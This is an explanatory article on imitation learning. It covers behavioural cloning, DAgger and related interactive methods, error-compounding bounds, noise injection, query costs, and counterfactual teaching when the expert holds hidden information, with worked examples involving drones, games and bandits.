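# Asking human experts what they would do in situations they did not bring about

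## Asking an expert about situations the learner creates

Imitation learning trains an AI system by example. Rules for flying a helicopter are hard to write, and so is a formula that scores how well a flight went. Recording someone who can already fly is comparatively easy, so developers collect recordings and train the system to act the same way. The person the system learns to imitate is the *expert* (in some studies the expert is another program), and the system in training is the *learner*.

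In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, for example, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) wanted a 420-gram quadrotor drone with one cheap camera to fly through a forest without hitting trees. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed and height, so the only decision was how fast to move left or right. A human pilot flew it with a joystick, and a computer stored each camera image with the command the pilot gave at that moment.

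A *state* is the situation at one moment, including as much of the past as matters for the next action. For the drone, this meant the current image plus a fading record of recent commands, the sideways drift, and how far the nose had turned from its starting direction. A *demonstration* is a record of the expert doing the whole task. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines demonstrations as the states the expert visited together with the actions the expert took there. Every state in a demonstration is therefore one that the expert's own actions led to.

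The most direct use of demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*. A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that turns states into actions, and behavioural cloning picks the policy that best predicts the recorded actions from the recorded states. If the policy gives probabilities for actions, training minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, so the learner comes to give high probability to what the pilot did. Developers train spam filters in much the same way, but a drone's turn determines what its camera sees a moment later, while a spam filter's verdict on one email doesn't affect which email arrives next.

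A good pilot steers round trees early, so most of the recorded flight is mostly straight, with trunks off to the side. The cloned controller is slightly worse than the pilot, so it drifts and eventually heads directly for a trunk, closer than the pilot ever came. It now needs a hard turn, but the training data contain none. The drone is in a *learner-reached state*, which is a state that the learner's own actions led to and that the expert might never have entered.

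More demonstrations of the same kind do little to fix this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. They trained a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Extra laps from the human driver did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. Similarly, in Super Mario Bros., the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from well back, so the demonstrations never showed Mario right up against a wall.

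### The DAgger loop

The remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it runs like this:

1. Collect demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the learner do the task under its own control, and record the states it gets into.
3. For each of those states, ask the expert for the right action.
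4. Add the new pairs of state and expert action to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After repeated rounds, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation. In the drone example, the developers let the drone fly toward the trunk in step 2, and a pilot indicates the hard turn that no demonstration contained in step 3.

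In the racing game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 images. The human drove only the first lap. After that, the learner alone controlled the kart, and the human's joystick positions were recorded in the dataset without affecting the steering. Over fifteen rounds the human gave roughly 15,000 answers, all but the first thousand or so while the learner was driving. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen.

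Part of DAgger's appeal is that the learner's errors reveal which situations to ask about, so nobody has to guess in advance and risk guessing badly. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) considers methods that query the expert about single states instead of collecting whole runs. It warns that if those states are chosen arbitrarily, many will be ones the expert rarely or never reaches, and the answers will teach the learner little.

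DAgger has a milder form of the same problem. The first few learners are bad and may reach states that a finished learner would never see. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, consider labeling these states needless work for the expert because, in their view, the expert must be asked everywhere only if the policy has to be optimal everywhere rather than just good enough. As a partial fix, Ross and colleagues let the system carry out the expert's action with some probability β during step 2 and the learner's action otherwise, with β shrinking from round to round. In the Mario game, halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 when the learner had full control from the second round (a whole stage is around 4,200 to 4,300). This small gain probably arose because the early data otherwise contained a great many images of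 Mario stuck in one spot.

### The expert as a function

DAgger's pseudocode writes each round's data as a set of pairs (s, π\*(s)), where π\* is the expert's policy. This assumes the expert works like a function, returning an action for any state. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, state the assumption in words, as access to a supervisor who can provide a control label for a given state, possibly with noise. Later papers make nearly the same assumption. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, model the expert as an oracle that receives one state or a sequence of states and returns the expert's action for each. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows the expert to be random, so the answer is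 sampled from the expert's policy at the queried state.

The assumption is true for some experts. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could start from any position and simulate exactly what each button press would lead to. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023), the expert was a large language model, which can continue any opening, including one it would not have written itself. The learner wrote a set number of tokens (the word fragments that such models process) at the start of an explanation of an unusual event, and the expert wrote the rest. That number increased by a fixed amount after each pass through the data.

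*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) objects that human demonstrators act on memory as well as on the current state, and may act differently when they meet the same state twice. The inconsistency is a minor problem, because the function representing the expert can return a probability distribution over actions. The usual way to handle memory is to include it in the state, as the drone's designers did with their record of recent commands.

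That reply is incomplete. In a state the learner reached, the recorded history consists of the learner's commands, which the pilot would not have given. The pilot was not aiming for a particular gap and had no plan for the next tree. So DAgger needs the pilot to answer the question "what would you do here, given that something else flew you here?" The question surely has an answer, since any pilot handed the controls at that instant would do something. The shakier part of the assumption is that the procedure for asking elicits that action and not some other one. Counterfactual teaching, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) proposes for cases where the expert knew something the learner cannot observe, depends on the same kind of answer.

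### What a method can demand of the expert

The requirement that the expert supply an action in state s can mean quite different things depending on how the expert came to face s.

The strictest reading is that the expert must reach s unaided while doing the task normally. Behavioural cloning requires this for every state it is meant to cover. This requirement is almost impossible to meet for the drone about to hit a trunk, because a pilot good enough to copy does not get into that situation. One could tell the pilot to fly badly on purpose, but the training data would then include the bad flying unless someone removed it.

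It is less demanding to *place* the expert in s, also called "parachuting", which means giving a person control in a state they did not bring about. Some methods require this. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) extended DAgger into an algorithm called AggreVaTe, in which the learner runs until a random moment and the system tries out an action. The expert then takes control until the end of the task, and the system adds the cost accumulated along the way to the dataset.

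The cost is useful because DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner could score well on agreement by driving off at once. Learning that going over the edge has a high cost requires seeing how the expert fares after each possible move, which an action label doesn't show. The expert has to continue from that point, or at least estimate the cost of continuing.

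DAgger itself only requires the expert to say what to do in s. Nobody has to hand over control or carry out the answer. Each pair (s, π\*(s)) records a state and an action, but not how the action turned out. The algorithm's guarantees require the expert's share of control, the probability β averaged over all rounds, to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows, because the learner has to be tested on states that its own actions lead to.

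A competent pilot would never end up a metre from a trunk and pointing at it, which would defeat a method that waits for the pilot to get there unaided. DAgger needs only the expert's answer about what to do in that state, so its feasibility depends on whether the action recorded in the dataset is the one the expert would really take. A developer can still place the expert in the state if that produces better answers.

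### Two ways to get an answer

Placing the expert in the situation produces an *enacted answer*, which is what the expert does when in control and facing the consequences. The usual method is a *takeover*, in which the expert takes or is given control while the learner is running. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) had a human driver watch the learner drive and take the wheel whenever the car got into an unsafe position. The driver kept uninterrupted control until the car was safe again, and only those recovery stretches went into the training data. Takeovers are common in current robotics. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a system in which sixteen two-armed robots send both their own runs and the corrections people carried out to one shared pool of training data.

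An expert placed in a situation the learner created lacks the lead-up that normally prepares them for the next move, and may need more time to react than the situation allows. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues warn against using their own method in fields where a human cannot quickly spot danger and respond to it. The situation is also real, so somebody has to let the learner get into trouble first, and a wrong move by the expert can cause a crash.

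The other route is the *hypothetical query*, in which the expert is shown or told the state and asked what they would do, but the answer is not carried out. When the expert answers from a recording of what the learner did, the result is a *retroactive label*. The query need not be verbal. The drone pilot pushed a real joystick while the learner flew, but the commands went only into the dataset, so they count here as hypothetical answers too.

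An expert who is asked about situations the learner creates has to predict the effect of an action without ever seeing it, and Laskey and colleagues found that the labels people give under these conditions can be highly inconsistent. Even experts who answer carefully and sincerely are reporting what they think they would do, and they might do something else at the controls.

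## When demonstrations alone are enough

A developer doesn't need to ask the expert about the states a learner reaches if ordinary demonstrations are enough to train it to perform reliably. Whether they are enough depends largely on whether the learner can recover from a mistake, and on whether its actions are discrete choices, like pressing a button, or continuous quantities, like a steering angle. Most of the theory assumes that the learner observes all the information the expert uses, since hidden information causes failures that more demonstrations don't fix.

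### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has T steps and every wrong action costs 1. In the states the expert visits, a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the run. Until its first slip, the learner is in states the expert might also have reached, so its chance of slipping stays around ε per step. After the slip it may be somewhere no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first slip at step t then costs T − t + 1. Adding up the possible times of the first slip gives at most

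εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2.

The usual bound is T²ε, about twice as large, because ε is only an average. All of the error could fall on the first step. The learner would then get that step wrong with probability Tε, and that mistake could lead to mistakes on all the remaining steps, for a total of T.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 wrong steps per run. If the errors are spread evenly, the expected number is about 5. Roughly nine runs in ten have no errors, and in the tenth the learner gets about half the steps wrong on average.

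DAgger trains the learner on the states it reaches, so the error rate ε applies there as well. One mistake no longer makes the next more likely, and the expected number of wrong steps is Tε. In the example this is 0.1, or one wrong step in ten runs on average. But ε may be higher with DAgger than with demonstrations alone, because the learner has to imitate the expert over a wider range of states.

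The improvement also depends on mistakes being recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert chooses every action after it. The general bound for DAgger is uTε, which is the 0.1 above if u is 1. If a mistake sets the task back by 20 steps, u is 20 and the bound is 2. If a mistake takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. Expert answers are therefore most valuable where a competent agent could recover quickly but the cloned learner doesn't know how.

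### When cloning does better than the bound

The T²ε bound describes the worst case, and cloning often works well in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes.

In the *easy* regime, the learner's policy class (the set of policies its architecture can represent) contains the expert's policy. Enough demonstrations then drive ε towards zero, so the T² multiplying it stops mattering. The advice is to collect as much data as possible and use a flexible model.

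In the *hard* regime, the learner can't represent the expert's policy, so some error remains however much data it gets. It also reaches states that the expert never visits, so no demonstration shows how to leave them, and a loss of order T²ε is unavoidable unless the developer consults the expert again.

In the *Goldilocks* regime, which lies in between, the learner still can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert visits every state the learner will visit, even if only rarely. Suppose the learner visits no state more than K times as often as the expert does. Cloning's total error over a run is then at most KuTε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With the numbers above, u = 1 and K = 5, that is 0.5 wrong steps per run. Once K reaches 100, the bound is no better than the worst case.

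For Goldilocks problems, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no new answers from the expert. One version runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how often it visits each state, and gives more weight to demonstration steps from states the learner visits more than the expert does. Reweighting changes the learner and therefore the states it visits, so ALICE either trains a separate policy for each time step in order or repeats the process until the policy and the weights settle. Under certain assumptions about the estimates, the loss falls to order Tε. The method can't help the drone in front of the trunk if the pilot never flew there, because there is no demonstration step to reweight.

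It is unclear how common each regime is. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems are Goldilocks problems, but their experiments mostly provide evidence about benchmarks. The standard imitation benchmarks turned out to be in the easy regime, and plain cloning solved them once the model was flexible enough. Good benchmark scores for cloning are therefore weak evidence that it will work on a road. For example, drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so a cloned car may learn that the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly, and then keep braking after it brakes by mistake.

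### Longer tasks need not be harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further for the easy regime. They study cloning with log loss, the −log π(a | s) objective that developers also use to train language models, and prove that its performance need not get worse as the task gets longer. The result holds under these conditions:

- The policy class contains the expert's policy.
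- The expert is deterministic, so the same state always gets the same action.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, so the policy class doesn't become more complex as T grows.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and some number R that doesn't grow with T.

With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not include T explicitly, but if every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².

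The learner's run and a deterministic expert's run are the same until the learner first does something different. So the chance that the learner departs from the expert during its own run equals the chance that it would disagree with the expert somewhere along the expert's run. Demonstrations measure the second chance directly, and a departure can't reduce performance by more than R.

A policy that errs with probability 0.001 per step departs from the expert in about 9.5% of 100-step runs. The chance that it matches the expert on every step of 100 demonstrations of that length is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A flaw has more chances to do damage in a longer task, but each demonstration is also more likely to expose it. The log |Π| term is there because, with enough candidate policies, a bad one may fit the data by luck.

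Foster and colleagues also prove that queries can't improve on this in general. Every method, interactive or not, has a shortfall of at least order T/n in some environment with two states and two actions, even though mistakes there can be corrected with little loss.

Human experts are unlikely to meet all the conditions. People don't always act the same way in the same situation, and when the expert's choices are random, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² again. But the same lower bound applies to interactive methods, so an expert's inconsistency is not by itself a reason to ask questions.

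A better reason for interaction is that the policy class doesn't contain the expert. Under the ordinary way of measuring the mismatch between the two, the error that remains after unlimited data is multiplied by RT, as in the old bound. Interaction can also help when each time step has its own separate policy, or when the expert's behaviour is complicated but correcting a mistake is simple. For the last case, Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task whose first action is very hard to imitate. A learner trained by behaviour cloning has to master the first action, but DAgger can get it wrong and learn the easy correction at the second step. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to help on some practical problems.

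The experiments fit the theory. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex policy. But every expert was a neural network with the same architecture as its learner. This guaranteed that the policy class contained the expert's policy, which a developer copying a human cannot assume.

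### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements makes sense for button presses, which a learner can match exactly. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the learner will disagree with the expert at almost every step, because even turning the wheel 3.001 degrees instead of 3 counts as a disagreement. The chance of at least one disagreement is then close to 1, and the bound is useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difficulty is real and not just a gap in the proof. The paper considers a smooth, deterministic expert in a *stable* system, where the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast whether or not the expert is in control. Even so, in some of these problems, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on demonstrations makes errors that exceed its errors on the expert's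 data by a factor that grows exponentially with T. An error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps and about 190 million times after 200, when the quadratic factor T² is only 40,000.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and too little data for the learner to tell which one it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but then the learner would not be imitating the expert. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well, however it was trained, therefore destabilises one of the systems, and small errors there grow at every step. If the system itself may be unstable, like a pole balanced on end, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for every method that uses demonstrations alone.

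This result is still about the worst case. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, and its shortfall didn't grow with T. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify exceptions to their result. Plain cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Less simple policies can also help, including diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point.

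Another way to keep errors from compounding is *action chunking*, in which the learner predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback. Constant correction by a slightly wrong policy can amplify errors that would fade if the stable system were left alone for a few steps. A car on ice does not meet the stability condition, but many robot arms roughly do, because the learned policy only chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

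### The price of one answer

Foster and colleagues compare methods by the number of runs, and each interactive run includes an expert answer at each of its T steps. Li and Zhang count individual answers and reach a different conclusion.

Li and Zhang's algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current learner, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the learner before the next run. Let C be the cost of one such answer divided by the cost of one recorded step of a demonstration. They assume that C is at least 1, because recording a step the expert is already taking is usually easier than stopping to ask a question.

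After N answers, STAGGER's shortfall is at most about uT · log |Π|/N. The same money would buy CN recorded steps, or CN/T full demonstrations, and cloning's shortfall would then be at most about RT · log |Π|/(CN). Single-state queries therefore have the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, the value of a whole run divided by the value lost to one mistake.

For example, if a run is worth 100 and a slip reduces that value by 5, R/u is 20. Asking the expert is then worthwhile if an answer costs three times as much as a recorded step, but not if it costs thirty times as much. If one slip can lose the whole run, R/u is 1 and the guarantee gives no reason to ask.

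This doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound, because STAGGER asks the expert about only one state per run and updates the learner before the next question. When an expert labels all T states of a run, the learner can't change its behaviour between answers. Li and Zhang estimate that labelling whole runs requires T times as many labelled states.

The theorem assumes a deterministic expert within the policy class and discrete actions. It also assumes that running the learner has no downside, which is reasonable in a simulator but not for a drone that breaks when it hits a tree.

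#### Combining demonstrations and queries

A developer can combine demonstrations with questions to the expert. Li and Zhang's mixed method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that disagrees with the demonstrations, then asks the expert questions to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone, and in some tasks the method does far better than both.

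Their example is an agent travelling along the edge of a cliff. A wrong action on the edge is fatal. Now and then the agent moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action sends it to a rest area. Leaving the rest area is easy for an agent that knows how, but the expert never makes the mistake that leads there. The sources of data fail for different reasons:

| Training data | What happens |
|---|---|
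| Demonstrations only | The learner never sees how to leave the rest area, so it must know the right action almost everywhere on the slope or risk getting stuck. |
| Queries only | Early learners fall off the cliff before they have seen much of the edge, so the questions cover it slowly. |
| Both | Demonstrations cover the edge, and a question or two teaches the learner to leave the rest area. |

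In a simulated version, cloning still did poorly even when its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. A mix that started with 800 recorded steps needed far fewer expert labels than either method alone. When the mix started with only 200, the learner had to fall off the edge before it could learn about it.

On four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states. When an answer cost twice as much as a recorded step, a suitable mix of demonstrations and answers did best overall. These costs were assumed, because the experts were neural networks that could answer instantly in any state. A person shown a single moment from the middle of a run first has to work out what is going on, which could push C well above 2. However, Li and Zhang note that correcting a short stretch during a takeover may cost less than answering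 a separate question about each state in it.

### Reaching the missing states without asking

Disturbing the expert during demonstrations can add some of the missing states. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to each of the expert's commands before the robot carries it out. The robot drifts off course, the expert steers it back, and the training data record the commands the expert intended. The learner gets examples of recovery, but the expert stays in control and faces the consequences throughout.

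The noise should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. In DART, the developer therefore trains a first policy on some demonstrations, measures how its actions differ from the expert's, and shapes the noise to match. If the learner tends to err in one joint of an arm, that joint gets more noise. The developer then scales the noise to match a guess of the final learner's total error, and collects more demonstrations with that noise.

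In simulated walking tasks with a program as the expert, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, the expert, whose actions DART disturbed, lost only 5% of its usual reward, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. On a real robot, a loss that large would mean many falls.

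Four people with robotics experience then taught a real robot to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each training method used 40 demonstrations per person. Plain cloning succeeded 49% of the time and DART 79%. With more noise, DART's success rate dropped to 72%, possibly because the noise interfered with people's control of the robot. The theory behind DART assumes that noise doesn't affect how the expert acts, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for humans.

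Researchers disagree about how carefully the noise has to be tuned. In the *DART* experiments, plain noise, which is untuned and equally strong in every direction, worked badly. But on Zhang and colleagues' humanoid task, plain noise was reliable, and both DAgger and DART could do worse, because DAgger collected data from poor early policies and DART sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively. The results may differ partly because Laskey and colleagues tried plain noise at only one fixed strength in the *DART* experiments. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the expert can recover from small disturbances, plain noise is enough to keep errors from growing exponentially, with no need for repeated queries.

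Noise only leads to states near the expert's path. The drone will learn from small pushes how to correct a slight drift towards a tree, but the pilot will correct the drift early, so the drone will rarely end up a metre from the trunk. Pushes strong enough to get it there would make the flight dangerous. Random noise may also fail to reproduce a systematic mistake, such as a learner consistently mistaking a certain kind of gap for open space and flying all the way in. Noise also adds nothing if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

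#### Changing where the task starts

A developer can also start demonstrations in unusual states. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to deal with misleading features. Their example is a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the demonstrations very well but is useless on the road.

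One method starts each demonstration in a randomly chosen state. For each feature the learner observes, it checks whether some part of the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and the expert's next few actions. For example, a pedestrian's position affects both what the camera sees and whether the driver brakes. The brake light at the start of a run is unrelated to the road, because no braking has happened yet. The method hides any feature that fails the check and trains by ordinary cloning on the rest.

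This method worked much better than plain cloning in two simple simulations, one of balancing a pole on a cart and one of reaching for a target with a two-joint arm. It did almost as well as covering the misleading feature by hand, though it still fell short on the arm task. The experts were control programs, and the method works only if the misleading feature is visible and can be separated from the useful ones.

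Starting the expert in unusual states should also produce demonstrations of getting out of awkward positions, but Pfrommer and colleagues did not test that benefit separately. Someone has to choose the starting states in advance and may miss the ones the learner will reach. Many of the states a learner reaches are also hard to set up directly. A developer can put a drone on the ground near a tree, but outside a simulator it is difficult to start it in mid-air, at full speed and drifting towards the trunk. Pfrommer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to set the state partway through a run in most real systems.

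### A test for whether to ask

A developer can settle most cases by training a clone first and looking at how it fails:

1. Let the cloned learner do the task, in a simulator or with someone ready to stop it. If it does well enough over full-length runs, don't ask.
2. If it does badly, measure its error on demonstrations kept out of training. A high error there means that the learner hasn't mastered even the expert's own states, so try more demonstrations or a more flexible model first.
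3. If that error is low, find where the failed runs first left familiar territory. For small drifts, add noise to new demonstrations, or try action chunking if the system is stable. For unfamiliar starting positions, record demonstrations from those positions.
4. If the failures begin in states that neither remedy reaches, estimate R/u. Ask the expert if an answer costs well under R/u times as much as a recorded step. If a single slip ends the task, spend the money on demonstrations of the stretch just before it.

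The price C in step 4 should be the price per usable answer. C doubles if the developer has to throw away half of the expert's answers because they are inconsistent, as can happen with retroactive labels.

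## When the expert knows something the learner does not

More demonstrations usually help at least a little. They stop helping when the expert acts on *hidden information*, which the expert knows when acting but the learner cannot observe.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but not the tail lights, which the drivers were watching. In the paper's toy version, the right choice of acceleration depends on the tail light of the car in front, and in any given traffic situation the light is equally likely to be on or off. The drivers always choose correctly. A learner that copies how often they accelerate in each situation can match the footage perfectly, but it accelerates at random and is right half the time.

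Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also work out when copying is safe, given a diagram of what causes what. The learner must observe enough to account for every link between the expert's action and the result, apart from the action's own effect. If the tail light influenced the drivers but did not affect how well the drive went, copying would be safe.

A learner that acts many times in a row can work out the hidden fact from what happens. But a learner trained on demonstrations tends to draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions.

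### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

A model trained on these recordings correctly predicts that the expert will open box 1 half the time and will always find the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, say box 1. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 held the prize every time the expert opened it, but the real chance is one half. This error is called *self-delusion*, in which the learner treats its own action as evidence of something only the expert knew.

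The mistake comes from confusing two ways of updating on an action. *Conditioning* on an action means treating it as a fact like any other, so that it changes beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. If the expert opens box 1, the prize is probably there, because that would explain the choice. *Intervening* means treating the action as imposed from outside, so that it changes beliefs about its effects but not about its causes. The usual notation for an intervention is do(a):

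- P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) = 1
- P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

In *interventional imitation*, the learner uses the second kind of update for all its own actions and treats its observations as ordinary evidence. It learns what the expert would do next in the resulting situation.

The recordings alone don't show which update is right. Suppose the organiser secretly waited for the player to choose and then put the prize in that box. The recordings would look the same, but opening box 1 would be an excellent reason to expect a prize there. The developer has to know that the prize was in place before the choice. If the learner is also told where the prize is, the two updates agree.

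Self-delusion does not affect the result of a game with one move, since the learner wins half the time whatever it believes. It does harm when the learner bases its next move on that belief.

### One pull of a five-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machine levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. In the version Ortega and colleagues use, the best of five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. The learner doesn't know, so it starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best.

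Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The table compares 1,000 runs in which the expert pulled arm 3 first with 1,000 runs in which the learner did.

| First pull is arm 3 | Expert's runs | Learner's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 600 | 200 |
| Arm 3 is best, and the pull pays nothing | 150 | 50 |
| Another arm is best | 400 | 800 |
| Another arm is best, and the pull pays nothing | 300 | 600 |
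| Share of unrewarded runs where arm 3 is best | 150 of 450 (33%) | 50 of 650 (8%) |

Conditioning gives the answer in the expert's column, because it assumes that whoever pulled arm 3 probably had a reason. Intervening gives the answer in the learner's column. In symbols, the belief in each arm θ after pulling arm a and seeing outcome o is proportional to

- P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) when conditioning, which is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 for arm 3 and 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 for each other arm.
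- P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) when intervening, which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for each other arm.

So a failed pull makes the conditioning learner more confident in the arm that failed. The failure divides the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by three, but the pull itself multiplies them by six, so each failed pull doubles the odds. After five failed pulls of arm 3 in a row, the conditioning learner's belief in it is 89%, while the intervening learner's is about 0.1%.

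Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls with each kind of update. Two of the three conditioning learners settled on a wrong arm. One pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only 5 times. All three intervening learners tried several arms and by the end pulled the best one nearly every time.

These simulations used exact probabilities, but trained networks behave the same way. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, trained a neural network with memory on the same bandit by behavioural cloning. They generated fresh expert data for every training update, so the network never ran short of demonstrations. The network came close to the ideal conditioning learner, and therefore did much worse than the expert when it chose its own arms.

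The cloned learner fails even in histories that the demonstrations cover. The expert sometimes pulls a wrong arm several times in a row, so enough demonstrations will include every possible history. The learner predicts what comes next in those histories as well as anyone could without knowing the best arm. It fails when it acts because it treats its own pulls as evidence about which arm is best, which only the expert's pulls are, since the expert knows the best arm.

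### Counterfactual teaching

To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, in which the learner acts and then trains on the action the expert would have taken at that point. It works like this:

1. Set up a task at random and tell the expert the hidden fact, but not the learner.
2. Have the learner give a probability to each possible action, based on the history so far.
3. Draw an action from those probabilities. This is the action that will be carried out.
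4. Ask the expert, who knows the hidden fact and has seen the same history, what they would do at this point.
5. Adjust the learner to give the expert's action a higher probability. The loss is −log P(expert's action), so the learner isn't penalised for the action it drew.
6. Discard the expert's answer. Let the environment respond to the learner's action, add the action and the response to the history, and go back to step 2.

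The learner can also train on predicting the environment's response in step 6, which Ortega and colleagues call *factual teaching*.

The method works because the learner chooses its actions without access to the hidden fact, so its actions in the training data carry no information about that fact. In the 650 unrewarded runs in the learner's column of the table, the expert would name arm 3 in 30 of the 50 runs where it is best and in 60 of the other 600. The learner is therefore trained to predict arm 3 in 90 of 650 runs, or 14%. In the expert's own 450 unrewarded runs, the expert pulls arm 3 again in 120, or 27%, and a cloned learner is trained to predict that instead. Both predictions are correct for the data they were trained on, but only the first learner's data match its situation when it acts alone.

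The procedure is very similar to the DAgger loop, in which the expert labels states the learner reaches, but it is needed for a different reason. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When the expert knows something the learner does not, the advantage remains however good the learner is. Unlike DAgger, counterfactual teaching requires the learner to remember the history and the expert to know the hidden fact in every training run.

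If the expert sometimes takes control during training, only the expert's actions in the history carry information about the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating observed and imposed actions as entirely different symbols. A developer who mixes the two in one run therefore needs to label each past action with who chose it.

### Why recordings can't supply the answers

Counterfactual teaching might seem possible with a large archive of demonstrations. The learner would choose an action, and the developer would look up what the expert did at that point.

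This works only for the first action. If the recorded expert pulled arm 1 and the learner chooses arm 3, the recording can supply the first label but not the second, because it doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 would bring back the error that the method is meant to remove, because arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings but in only 20% of the runs where the learner picks it.

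Ortega and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the archive contained every possible sequence, so a shortage of data isn't the cause. Logged conversations have the same problem, because a user's next message is a reply to what the assistant actually said. Solving it requires some further assumption about the hidden information, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded how to build one into training as an open problem.

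### What the expert has to do

The bandit expert's job is easy because the best arm stays the same whatever the learner has done. Most experts have to take the history into account. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) use the example of a trader who knows from a private source whether a stock is about to rise. Suppose the trader knows it will rise, and the learner has just sold everything. To say what they would do next, the trader has to use the private information while starting from a position they would never have taken.

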